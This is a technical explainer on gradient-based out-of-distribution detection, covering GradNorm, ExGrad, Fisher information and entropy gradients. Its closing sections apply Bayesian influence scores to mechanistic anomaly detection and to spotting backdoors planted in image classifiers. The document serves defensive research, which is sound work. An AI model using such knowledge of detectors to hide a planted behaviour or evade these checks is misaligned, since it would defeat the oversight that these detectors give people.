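Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, argue that training on the OOD datasets can overfit the test data and doesn't suit deployment, where nobody knows in advance what the anomalies will be. They reran the method on an ImageNet network, training the auxiliary classifier on the gradients of uniform noise instead of real OOD images. Averaged over four OOD datasets, the FPR95 was 70.15%, close to the energy score's 71.03% on the same network and well above the 54.70% of their own method, GradNorm. But on photographs of textures, which may resemble noise more than plants or landscapes do, the auxiliary classifier did better than GradNorm, with an FPR95 of 43.39% compared with 61.42%.

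An ablation in the 2023 paper also suggests that the confounding label contributes less than the auxiliary classifier, which was trained on OOD examples and could get most of the same information from predicted-label gradients. Lee and colleagues replaced the all-ones label with the predicted label and kept the binary cross-entropy and the classifier's training the same. For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.998 on SVHN and from 0.969 to 0.951 on ImageNet. The largest drop, from 0.749 to 0.710, was on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

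There is some evidence on how well such a classifier transfers to anomalies it has not seen, though it comes from adversarial images, which are altered slightly to deceive the network. Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on one type of attack and tested it on others. With a ResNet, the AUROC stayed above 0.90 for five unseen attacks but was 0.61 for a sixth, the "semantic" attack, compared with 0.90 when the classifier had trained on that attack.

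### GradNorm and the uniform label

GradNorm needs neither class labels nor OOD examples. Its target is the uniform label u, which gives every class the probability 1/C. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform label to the prediction, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D_KL(u‖p) = Σ_k (1/C) log((1/C) / p_k) = −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k − log C

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy with u as its target, and the second is a constant, which has no gradient. By the general formula, the gradient at the logits is therefore

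∂D_KL/∂f = p − u

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier write the same score as the length of the average loss gradient over all labels, which is equivalent because the one-hot labels average to u.

GradNorm backpropagates this gradient to a chosen set of weights, normally those of the last layer, and takes the L1 norm. With ‖h‖₁ = 1, that is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and 1/C. For input A, it is 0.665 + 0.332 + 0.332 = 1.33. The three inputs come out in the opposite order from before:

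| Input | Predicted probabilities | Norm with the predicted label | Norm with the uniform label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.004 | 1.33 |
| B | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| C | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.17 |

With the uniform label, a large gradient norm now indicates an ID input. Training pushes the network to concentrate its probability on one class, so its predictions for familiar images are usually far from uniform and produce large gradients. When the model is undecided about an input, its prediction nearly matches the uniform label and the gradient is small. *DAVIS* (2026), a more recent paper on OOD detection, describes GradNorm with the same convention, in which a lower score means the input is more likely to be OOD.

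This is the reverse of Lee and AlRegib's intuition that an unfamiliar input needs a larger update, even though the two methods use almost the same artificial label. The entries of the all-ones label sum to C, so in ordinary cross-entropy its gradient would be Cp − (1, …, 1) = C(p − u), which is GradNorm's gradient multiplied by the number of classes. The disagreement about direction must therefore come from other differences between the methods. Lee and AlRegib use binary cross-entropy and gradients from every layer, and their auxiliary classifier can learn either direction from its examples, whereas GradNorm has to fix the direction in advance.

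The uniform label doesn't solve the problem of confident errors. If A is a picture of a cat and the three classes are digits, its norm of 1.33 is almost the maximum for three classes, so GradNorm accepts the picture as in-distribution. When features are equal in size, both this score and the predicted-label score depend only on the predicted probabilities. But features differ in size, and Huang and colleagues attribute GradNorm's advantage to its combination of a feature term and an output term.

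### GradNorm on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues ran their main test on a ResNetv2-101, a deep image network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They used four OOD datasets: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and close-up photographs from Textures. They chose the images so that none of the categories overlapped with ImageNet's, which makes this a test of semantic shift. They explicitly leave covariate shift aside, on the ground that a model should continue to make predictions there. The table shows FPR95 in percent, so lower is better:

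| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 |
| Energy score | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 |

This was a large improvement in 2021. The average false positive rate was 16.33 percentage points lower than with the energy score, the best competing method, and the average AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.863. But the detector was still weak, since it accepted more than half of the OOD images at this threshold.

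GradNorm's advantage was smaller on a second network, a DenseNet-121, where its average FPR95 was 41.00% against 51.29% for energy. The average AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.881 and 0.873. On smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, GradNorm again had the lowest average FPR95, but it did worse than energy on Places365, another dataset of scenes. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, it accepted 57.85% of the Places365 images, compared with 46.48% for energy.

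### The choice of label, layer and norm

To isolate the effect of the label, Huang and colleagues computed the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient with the predicted label and reversed its sign, so that small gradients counted as ID. The uniform label did far better on the ImageNet benchmark. On SUN, its FPR95 was 48.35 points lower, which implies an FPR95 of about 95% for the predicted label, the same as random guessing. Gradients computed with the predicted label were generally smaller for ID images, but the ID and OOD values overlapped heavily.

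Huang and colleagues say the difference arises because the uniform label uses information from all the classes. Feature size may be another reason. ID images tended to have larger features in this network, which lengthens their gradients under either label. Confident predictions lengthen the gradients further under the uniform label. They shorten them under the predicted label, which partly cancels the effect of the larger features. This cancellation would also help explain why the predicted label did so much worse here than the softmax probability, which leaves out feature size.

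The choice of layer also mattered. With the uniform label, the average FPR95 was 54.70% for the last layer's weights and 69.35% for all the parameters together. Among the network's four main blocks, it ranged from 74.34% in the second to 65.07% in the fourth. This is some evidence against the idea that gradients are useful because they collect information from the whole network. However, a single norm gives every entry equal weight, whereas an auxiliary classifier can learn which layers are informative.

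GradNorm's lead also depends on the L1 norm. With the Euclidean norm, its average FPR95 rises from 54.70% to 76.83%, worse than the energy score and about equal to the maximum softmax probability. Huang and colleagues suggest that higher-order norms give too much weight to the largest entries of the gradient. Their default layer and norm did best on the same four OOD datasets used for the main result, so 54.70% may be somewhat optimistic for new data. However, the same settings also did well on average in the CIFAR experiments.

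Larger models did worse when Huang and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks from one family, which differ in depth and width. The average FPR95 rose from 55.84% for the 101-layer network of standard width to 66.20% for a network of the same depth but three times as wide, and the AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.789. They suggest that too many parameters make the gradients of ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart. The comparison covers only one family and gives no matching figures for the energy score, so it doesn't show whether larger models make OOD detection harder for gradient-based methods in particular or for detectors in general.

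Lee and colleagues (2023) ran an early independent test of GradNorm, and the results depended heavily on the network. With a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, GradNorm's AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.98 on all six OOD datasets. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the OOD data, it was 0.594, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported 0.967 for the same two datasets with a smaller ResNet-20. With a DenseNet trained on SVHN, it ranged from 0.377 to 0.425. An AUROC below 0.5 means that OOD inputs usually had larger gradients than in-distribution inputs, the opposite of what GradNorm relies on.

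## What do label-averaged gradients and entropy losses measure?

A predicted or uniform label replaces the missing label with a single target. Another option is to compute the loss gradient for every possible label and average the gradients, weighting each by the probability the model gives that label. One can also differentiate the entropy of the prediction, which needs no label. Both methods have problems as measures of the model's uncertainty. The weighted gradients cancel out unless one averages their lengths instead, and the entropy gradient is small both when the model is certain and when it is completely undecided.

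### The average gradient is always zero

Take an input and weight each possible label y by the probability p_y that the model gives it. The residual for label y is p − e_y, so the average residual is

Σ_y p_y (p − e_y) = p − p = 0

The first p appears because the weights sum to 1, and the second because Σ_y p_y e_y is the probability vector p. Backpropagation is linear, so it turns an average of residuals into the same average of parameter gradients. The average gradient is therefore zero for every parameter and every input.

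For input B, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the first entries of the three residuals are −0.10, 0.90 and 0.90. Weighted by the probabilities, they sum to −0.090 + 0.072 + 0.018 = 0. The sum is zero because no change to the parameters would improve the model's average fit to labels drawn from its own probabilities.

A score that is zero for every input can't detect anything, so its AUROC should be 0.5. Yet *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) reports higher values for the squared norm of this average. Across six pairs of datasets drawn from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the mean AUROC was 0.725 with the gradients of all layers and 0.741 with those of the last layer. The paper does not explain why these values differ from 0.5.

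Numerical error may be the cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so terms that should cancel can leave a small remainder whose size may depend on the features and probabilities. Or the code may have drawn random labels instead of summing over all the classes. With m random labels, the expected squared length of the average gradient is 1/m of the mean squared length of the individual gradients, and that mean differs between inputs.

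Wang and Ji (2024) got different results in a second test, reported in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*. The norm of the average gradient had AUROCs between 0.30 and 0.73, with six of eight dataset pairs below 0.5. Their main text doesn't explain these results either. They seem to have treated large values as a sign of OOD data for every method, since their AUROCs for GradNorm, where large values indicate ID data, are only 0.11 to 0.28. Reversing the direction for the average gradient would raise those six pairs above 0.5 but push the other two, both CIFAR-10 pairs, below it.

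### ExGrad averages the lengths

The gradients no longer cancel if one takes the norm of each before averaging. Igoe and colleagues call this score ExGrad:

ExGrad(x) = Σ_y p_y ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖

In the last layer, the L1 norm for label y is 2(1 − p_y) · ‖h‖₁, as before. Substituting this into the average gives

ExGrad(x) = 2‖h‖₁ Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k)

With ‖h‖₁ = 1, each label contributes its probability times its gradient norm:

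| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998 × 0.004 | 0.001 × 1.998 | 0.001 × 1.998 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.90 × 0.20 | 0.08 × 1.84 | 0.02 × 1.96 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.40 × 1.20 | 0.35 × 1.30 | 0.25 × 1.50 | 1.31 |

Large values now suggest OOD data, and input C is the most suspect. The sum Σ p_k(1 − p_k) is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the model's predicted distribution would differ. It is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/C, when all C classes are equally likely.

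ExGrad puts the three inputs in the same order as the predicted-label norm does. For confident predictions, it is about twice that norm, because the likely label and all the unlikely ones together contribute roughly equal amounts. The two unlikely labels of input A, for example, have large gradients but a weight of only 0.001 each. Averaging therefore doesn't solve the problem of confident errors.

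The choice of weights matters too. Suppose that every label has the weight 1/C, but one still takes the norms before averaging. In the last layer, the average L1 norm is then

(1/C) Σ_k 2(1 − p_k) · ‖h‖₁ = 2(1 − 1/C) · ‖h‖₁

The score no longer depends on the probabilities and measures only the size of the features. Igoe and colleagues tested this version and found a mean AUROC of 0.850, with a range of 0.606 to 0.995 across dataset pairs. GradNorm also uses equal weights, but it averages the gradients before taking the norm, so its score still depends on the probabilities.

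### Expected gradient length and Fisher information

Igoe and colleagues present ExGrad as a new score, but it has the same formula as expected gradient length, which Settles, Craven and Ray introduced for active learning in 2007. After training, the total gradient on the existing labelled data is close to zero, so the gradient of one new example approximates the next update to the model. The active-learning method averages the gradient's length over the possible labels, then selects the examples with the highest averages for labelling, because these should change the model most.

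The squared version has a name in statistics. The Fisher information matrix of one input averages the product of each label's gradient with itself:

F(x) = Σ_y p_y ∇ℓ(x, y) ∇ℓ(x, y)ᵀ

The trace of F(x), the sum of its diagonal entries, is Σ_y p_y ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖₂², the average squared Euclidean length of the label gradients. Because the average gradient is zero, F(x) is also the covariance matrix of the gradients, and its trace is their total variance. The spread of the label gradients therefore contains information about the input, even though their mean does not.

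For the last layer's weights, the trace is ‖h‖₂² Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k). It has the same probability factor as ExGrad but multiplies that factor by the squared Euclidean length of the features. With features of length 1, the values for A, B and C are 0.004, 0.18 and 0.66. Igoe and colleagues tested the average squared norm without calling it Fisher information. Its mean AUROC was 0.919 for the last layer and 0.921 for all layers, close to ExGrad's 0.925 and 0.926.

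The trace also measures how sensitive the prediction is to random changes in the parameters. If the parameters shift by a small vector δ, the divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ δᵀF(x)δ. If the shifts are random and independent across parameters, each with variance σ², the average divergence is approximately ½σ² times the trace. Wang and Ji prove that ExGrad is proportional to an upper bound on the expected divergence under small perturbations.

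Wang and Ji use this result to argue that gradients can measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from randomness in the data and remains however much data the model has seen. Their argument connects parameter perturbations to Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution over parameters. It assumes unlimited training data, which they acknowledge is hard to achieve.

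The last-layer formula doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Input C scores 1.31 whether the model has never seen anything like it or it is an ordinary ID image whose classes overlap and the model has learned the correct probabilities. In the second case, an OOD detector would raise a false alarm. The ambiguity is less of a problem in active learning, where a label for an ambiguous image may still be useful. Telling the two cases apart requires information from the features or earlier layers.

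### How well ExGrad detects OOD inputs

ExGrad's results depend heavily on the benchmark. Its mean AUROC was slightly above 0.92 on the six small dataset pairs, but 0.694 on the four-dataset ImageNet benchmark that Huang and colleagues used for GradNorm. On the ImageNet benchmark, GradNorm scored 0.864, and the probability factor Σ p_k(1 − p_k), used without the gradient, scored 0.799.

One likely reason is that feature size works against the probability factor, as it did with the predicted label. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Igoe and colleagues also multiplied the feature size by one minus the probability factor, which made both parts larger for ID images, and the average still fell from 0.799 to 0.748. They suspect the large number of classes is involved.

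Wang and Ji compared ExGrad with two scores that use no gradient, the entropy of the prediction and the amount the prediction changes when they add random noise to the parameters. They also introduced REGrad, which replaces the weight p_y in the Fisher trace with its square root, so less likely labels count more. For inputs A and C with unit-length features, the last-layer trace is about 164 times as large for C as for A, while the REGrad value is about 9 times as large. Their full method also gives more weight to later layers and averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input.

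The table gives their AUROCs:

| ID data | OOD data | Entropy | Parameter noise | ExGrad | Full REGrad method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.982 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.889 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.911 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.886 | 0.911 |
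| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.883 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.534 | 0.510 | 0.800 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.423 | 0.394 | 0.769 | 0.791 |

ExGrad's AUROC is within 0.02 of entropy's on the first six pairs and never clearly better, but it is much higher on CIFAR-100. Entropy's AUROC of 0.423 on CIFAR-100 means the network's predictions were usually more confident for unfamiliar scenes than for test images from its own dataset. ExGrad must have used information beyond the output probabilities, but both results come from one network design, a ResNet-152, and need to be confirmed on others.

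Parameter noise behaved like ExGrad on the first six pairs, as the theory predicts for small perturbations, but like entropy on CIFAR-100. Perhaps the noise was too large there for the approximation to hold. The theory also gives only an upper bound, so parameter noise and ExGrad need not rank inputs the same way.

REGrad's square-root weights account for a small part of the gain. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, these weights raised the AUROC from 0.800 to 0.814. Giving more weight to later layers raised it to 0.873, and adding the noisy copies raised it to 0.881. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the noisy copies gave the largest gain, from 0.903 to 0.923.

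Wang and Ji's active-learning test gives ExGrad little support. They used each score to choose new training examples over ten rounds and averaged the resulting accuracies over four datasets. ExGrad reached 47.11%, entropy 46.03%, and the norm of the average gradient 46.91%. That norm should be zero for every input, so it should give no reason to prefer one example over another. On MNIST, results for all three scores varied by two to four percentage points between runs, so differences this small are weak evidence that one score is better.

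### The gradient of entropy

Entropy needs no label because it depends only on the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

It is zero for a certain prediction and reaches its maximum, log C, for a uniform one. Differentiating with respect to one logit requires the derivative of the softmax: ∂p_j/∂f_k is p_k(1 − p_k) if j = k and −p_j p_k otherwise. By the chain rule,

∂H/∂f_k = −p_k(log p_k + 1) + p_k Σ_j p_j(log p_j + 1)

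Since Σ_j p_j log p_j = −H and the probabilities sum to 1, this simplifies to

∂H/∂f_k = −p_k(log p_k + H)

The L1 norm of this vector, multiplied by ‖h‖₁, gives the norm for the last layer's weights. For the three inputs, again with ‖h‖₁ = 1, entropy and its gradient give different rankings:

| Input | Entropy | Norm of the entropy gradient | ExGrad | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 1.33 |
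| B | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| C | 1.08 | 0.15 | 1.31 | 0.17 |

Input C has the highest entropy, but input B has the largest entropy gradient. The gradient vanishes for both certain and uniform predictions. As a prediction approaches certainty, each probability approaches 0 or 1 and each entry of the gradient tends to zero. For a uniform prediction over C classes, log p_k = −log C and H = log C, so the two terms cancel. Entropy is at its maximum there, so its gradient is zero.

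The gradient's norm therefore can't rank inputs by uncertainty. With two classes, the norm is largest when the top probability is about 0.82, and it is the same at 0.60 as at about 0.97. The problem remains with more classes. If there are 1,000 classes and the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 999, the norm is 0.85 when the top probability is 0.1, 3.45 when it is 0.5, and 1.64 when it is 0.9.

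Averaging over labels gives another way to see why this happens. If ℓ_y = −log p_y is the loss for label y, then H = Σ_y p_y ℓ_y, so entropy is the model's expected loss under its own probabilities. Differentiating it gives two sums:

∇H = Σ_y ℓ_y ∇p_y + Σ_y p_y ∇ℓ_y

The second sum is the average loss gradient, which is zero. The first sum comes from changes in the weights p_y, and since ∇p_y = −p_y ∇ℓ_y, it equals −Σ_y p_y ℓ_y ∇ℓ_y. The entropy gradient is thus an average of the label gradients with each label's loss as an extra weight. When the prediction is uniform, every label has the same loss, and the gradients cancel as before.

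### Entropy and GradNorm use opposite divergences

Entropy is also related to the distance from the uniform label u. Writing out the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prediction to u gives

D_KL(p‖u) = Σ_k p_k log(C p_k) = log C − H

Since log C is constant, minimising entropy is the same as maximising D_KL(p‖u), and the gradients of the two differ only in sign. GradNorm uses the divergence with its arguments reversed, D_KL(u‖p), whose gradient at the logits is p − u.

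Both divergences and their gradients are zero for a uniform prediction. As the prediction approaches certainty, D_KL(p‖u) levels off because it can't exceed log C. But D_KL(u‖p) includes −log p_k for every class with equal weight, so it grows without bound when any probability approaches zero.

Raising the first logit of input A by 1 increases GradNorm's divergence from 3.51 to 4.17, but increases D_KL(p‖u) only from 1.083 to 1.092. Input A therefore has a large gradient under GradNorm and almost none under entropy. GradNorm can separate confident predictions from undecided ones by gradient size because its divergence keeps growing as confidence rises.

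### Entropy as a score and its gradient as a score

A brief search found no published test of the entropy gradient's norm as an OOD score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's benchmark of 22 scores includes GradNorm but neither ExGrad nor a score based on the entropy gradient. It is therefore unclear how well the entropy gradient separates ID from OOD inputs, but the formula gives reason for doubt. A detector that flags large values would accept an OOD input with a uniform prediction, even though its entropy would make it the most suspect.

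Entropy itself is a common OOD score and needs only a forward pass. *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) uses negative entropy (so high values indicate ID data) because it depends on all the output probabilities instead of only the largest.

In practice, entropy can detect OOD data about as well as the maximum softmax probability. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (Zhan, Zhou and Shen, 2026) compared the two scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy. With CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data, the AUROC was 0.862 for entropy and 0.861 for the maximum softmax probability. With SVHN as far-OOD data, the figures were 0.884 and 0.882. The SVHN results had a standard deviation of about 0.03 across training runs. In some runs the network classified SVHN's images of house numbers with high confidence, which made their entropy low.

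None of these results is evidence for the entropy gradient. That gradient is small both when the network labels an OOD image confidently, which gives low entropy, and when it is completely undecided, which gives high entropy.

### Entropy gradients in active learning

Some active-learning methods rank unlabelled inputs by the norm of their entropy gradient. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) justify this with influence functions in *Boosting Active Learning via Improving Test Performance*. They derive an upper bound on how much the total test loss would rise if a training example were absent, and this bound grows with the example's gradient norm. Labelling examples with large gradients should therefore keep the bound on the test loss low. However, a large bound does not guarantee a large effect, because the effect also depends on the gradient's direction.

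Wang and colleagues propose two label-free substitutes for the true gradient norm. The first averages the loss over all possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and differentiates the average. The second differentiates the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the average equals the entropy (Σ_y p_y ℓ_y = H), so the two gradients are the same. The two methods' nearly identical results are consistent with this. If the code held the probability weights constant while differentiating, however, the first gradient would be zero.

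Entropy is easier to compute than an average over labels when each input has many outputs. Wang and colleagues also tested semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, on street scenes with 19 classes and 688 × 688 pixels. Such an image has too many possible labellings to list, but one can compute the entropy at each pixel directly.

In classification on CIFAR-10, the entropy method reached an accuracy of 91.77% with 12,500 labelled images, while two competing methods needed 2,500 and 5,000 more to reach a similar accuracy. With 40% of the training images, it reached 94.39%, higher than the 93.16% reached by a network trained on all of them.

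Wang and colleagues also checked whether the entropy gradient finds the images with the largest true-label gradients. They temporarily revealed the labels and compared the 2,500 images their method selected with the 2,500 that had the largest true-label gradient norms. The overlap rose from 677 images in the first round to 2,443 (98%) in the last. The final overlap is surprising because the true-label norm is largest for confident errors, and the last-layer formula gives these a very small entropy gradient. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this.

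*LPLgrad* (2024) uses the same idea, treating entropy as a loss and requesting labels for the inputs with the largest gradient norms. In these experiments, the unlabelled images come from the same datasets as the labelled ones, and the aim is to find useful training examples among them, so success doesn't show that the score detects OOD data.

### Entropy gradients at test time

Test-time adaptation uses the entropy gradient to change a model after deployment, usually to recover accuracy under covariate shift. *Tent* (2020) minimises the entropy of predictions on incoming test data by adjusting how the network transforms its features. This requires no labels, but it makes the model more confident whether or not its predictions are correct.

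A model can reach zero entropy by assigning every input to the same class with complete certainty. *REALM* (2023) reports this kind of collapse for Tent and MEMO when they update on one input at a time. MEMO minimises the entropy of the average prediction over altered copies of an input. *REALM* identifies noisy inputs as a primary cause of the collapse, and lists high learning rates and mixtures of different shifts as other possible causes.

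Attempts to prevent collapse provide some evidence on how entropy relates to the size of its gradient. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) introduces SAR, a method to limit the damage from inputs with large, noisy gradients. The researchers judged filtering directly by gradient norm infeasible, so they looked for an entropy threshold instead. Removing high-entropy inputs eliminated only some of the large gradients, because some low-entropy inputs also produced them. The formula allows this, since B has a much lower entropy than C but a larger gradient.

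SAR deals with these remaining inputs by moving the model towards flat regions of the loss, where a large update does less harm. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) repeats this analysis and adds a second safeguard that acts on the features. Both papers treat large entropy gradients as a threat to the model's stability, but their results don't show that the inputs producing them are OOD.

A small entropy gradient is no guarantee of a safe update either. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) derives a condition for a linear classifier with two classes, coded as +1 and −1. Let v(x) be the features of the input used for the update, ŷ its predicted class, and d the difference between the average features of the two classes in the test data. The update reduces the separation between the classes whenever

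ŷ v(x) · d < 0

Suppose the first feature describes an object's shape and the second its background, and the model gives both a weight of 1. An input with features (1, 3) then has a logit of 4, so the model confidently predicts class +1, mainly because of the background. If the backgrounds have partly switched classes in the test data, so that d = (1, −0.5), the product (1, 3) · d is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the update makes the two classes harder to tell apart. The size of the entropy gradient affects how much harm the update does, but not whether it is harmful.

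Adaptation methods also need a way to handle inputs that belong to none of the model's classes, because lowering their entropy would push the model towards a confident wrong answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes methods that update only on inputs whose entropy is below a threshold, and a few that maximise entropy for specific tasks. One of the entropy-maximising methods, AUTO, updates the model on unknown samples. Choosing whether to lower or raise the entropy requires first judging whether the input is OOD, which can't be done from the entropy gradient.

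## Can influence scores be computed for unlabelled inputs?

Influence scores can be computed for unlabelled inputs if the observable depends only on the input and the model. The usual observable, the loss on a test example, requires a label.

An influence score might catch OOD inputs that gradient norms miss. GradNorm and ExGrad score each input by itself, and both tend to accept an OOD input that the model classifies confidently. An influence score compares the input with other examples, so a confident prediction can still look unusual if it depends on the parameters differently from predictions for normal data.

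Lyons Keenan and colleagues use this comparison for mechanistic anomaly detection, the task of recognising when a model reaches its output through an unusual internal process. Checking the output is not enough, because normal and abnormal processes can produce the same answer.

### Two changes to the usual influence score

Functional attribution is meant for someone who has a trained model but not its training data, and who has a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally. It measures how far the trusted examples can explain the model's behaviour on a new input. If small parameter changes affect the model's behaviour on the new input and on some trusted examples in the same way, the model probably processes them similarly. If no trusted example shows a similar response, the detector flags the new input.

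This requires two changes to the usual method. The first is to replace the training data with the trusted set. The aim is then to find out whether a prediction is related to examples known to be normal, rather than which training examples caused it. The trusted examples need not have been in the training set, and in the backdoor tests on image models they came from the test set.

The second change replaces the true label of the new input with the predicted label:

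φ(w) = ℓ(x, ŷ; w)

Here ŷ is the label predicted at the trained parameters w*. It stays fixed while the parameters w vary, so φ shows how stable the model's original prediction is.

The method assigns predicted labels to the trusted examples as well, but only the new input can be unlabelled. The method still needs true labels for a separate part of the normal data, because it uses the loss on that part to guide the parameter sampling.

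### Influence as a covariance

Lyons Keenan and colleagues avoid inverting the Hessian by using the Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues, which replaces the single trained parameter vector with a probability distribution over parameters. The distribution is proportional to exp(−L(w)), where L(w) is the training loss, so parameters with lower loss are more probable.

Extra weight ε on an example z multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−ε ℓ(z; w)), before rescaling so that the probabilities again sum to 1. Parameters that fit z badly become less probable, which shifts the average value of the observable. Per unit of extra weight, the shift is

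BIF(z, φ) = −Cov(ℓ(z; w), φ(w))

Suppose there are only two possible parameter vectors, and they are equally probable. The first gives a loss of 0 on z and an observable of 2, and the second gives a loss of 1 and an observable of 4. The covariance is 0.5, so the influence is −0.5. An extra weight of 0.1 on z multiplies the second vector's relative probability by exp(−0.1) = 0.905. The average of the observable falls from 3 to 2.95, as the formula predicts.

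Sampling from all the plausible parameters of a deep network is infeasible, so Kreer and colleagues stay near the trained ones. In the notation of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, the local distribution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where L is now the loss on normal data. A larger β restricts the parameters more strongly to those that fit these data, and a larger γ keeps them closer to w*.

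If the distribution is narrow and roughly Gaussian, the losses are approximately linear within it. The covariance then becomes a weighted product of two gradients:

Cov(ℓ(z; w), φ(w)) ≈ ∇ℓ(z; w*)ᵀ Σ ∇φ(w*), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

H is the Hessian of L. Apart from the sign, this is the classical influence formula with damping, so Σ gives the most weight to directions where the loss on normal data is nearly flat.

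The Gaussian approximation isn't strictly valid for deep networks, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer it only as geometric intuition. The sampled covariance doesn't rely on this approximation, but it depends on how well the sampler explores the distribution. Kreer and colleagues tested this by predicting how test losses change when a network is retrained on random subsets of the data. On CIFAR-10, their method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to classical influence functions. It did worse on a small language model, which they attribute to harder sampling.

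### From loss traces to an anomaly score

The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starts at w*. Each step moves the parameters slightly down the loss gradient of a random batch of normal data, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. In the image experiments on backdoors, Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250. At every remaining step they recorded the loss of each trusted and test input, giving a trace of 1,750 losses per input.

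Four steps are enough to show how the comparison works:

| Parameter draw | Loss of trusted example | Loss of test input 1 | Loss of test input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The loss on test input 1 rises and falls with the loss on the trusted example, so their correlation is 1. Test input 2 has a correlation of 0, so it looks more anomalous.

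The default score uses this correlation instead of the covariance because anomalous inputs often have losses that vary a lot under small parameter changes. An input with a correlation of 0.2 has a larger covariance than one with a correlation of 0.9 if its loss varies ten times as much.

A third option, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), also penalises differences in the average and spread of the two traces:

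CCC = 2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here σ₁₂ is the covariance, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages. For test input 1 the CCC is only 0.4, because its losses are twice those of the trusted example.

Each test input has one value for every trusted example. The simplest way to combine these values is to take their mean. For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues also average within each class and keep the highest class average, since a normal input should resemble the trusted examples of at least one class.

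### What correlation changes for confident predictions

The gradient approximation suggests why correlation might help with confident errors. If we consider only the last layer and assume that the perturbations have the same variance in every direction, the covariance of two traces is proportional to the dot product of their gradients. Dividing by the traces' standard deviations cancels the gradients' lengths, so the correlation is approximately the cosine between the residuals times the cosine between the feature vectors.

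We can use the earlier class 1 training point, with the residual (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), as a trusted example and compare inputs A and B with it. With their predicted labels, A's residual is (−0.002, 0.001, 0.001) and B's is (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02). If all the feature vectors are the same and have length 1, the residual products are 0.0009 for A and 0.048 for B. The correlations, which don't depend on the size of the gradients, are 0.98 for A and 0.99 for B.

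If A is a picture of a cat and its features are at right angles to those of the trusted digits, its correlation with them is 0, however confident the prediction. So correlation can reveal a confident error that the gradient norm would miss, but only if the features or earlier layers respond differently to the picture than to the digits. For an input like A, the first-order terms are also so small that the terms the approximation omits may matter.

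The same calculation supports comparing an input only with trusted examples of its predicted class. A trusted example of class 2 with the residual (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) has a cosine of −0.87 with B. Averaging over all trusted examples mixes negative values like this one with the positive values from B's predicted class.

### Why the predicted label suits backdoor detection

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training, so that certain inputs produce an output the attacker has chosen. The detector has to assess how the model reached this output, so the predicted label is the right one to use even when it is wrong. A loss on the true label would measure how the parameters affect an answer the model did not give.

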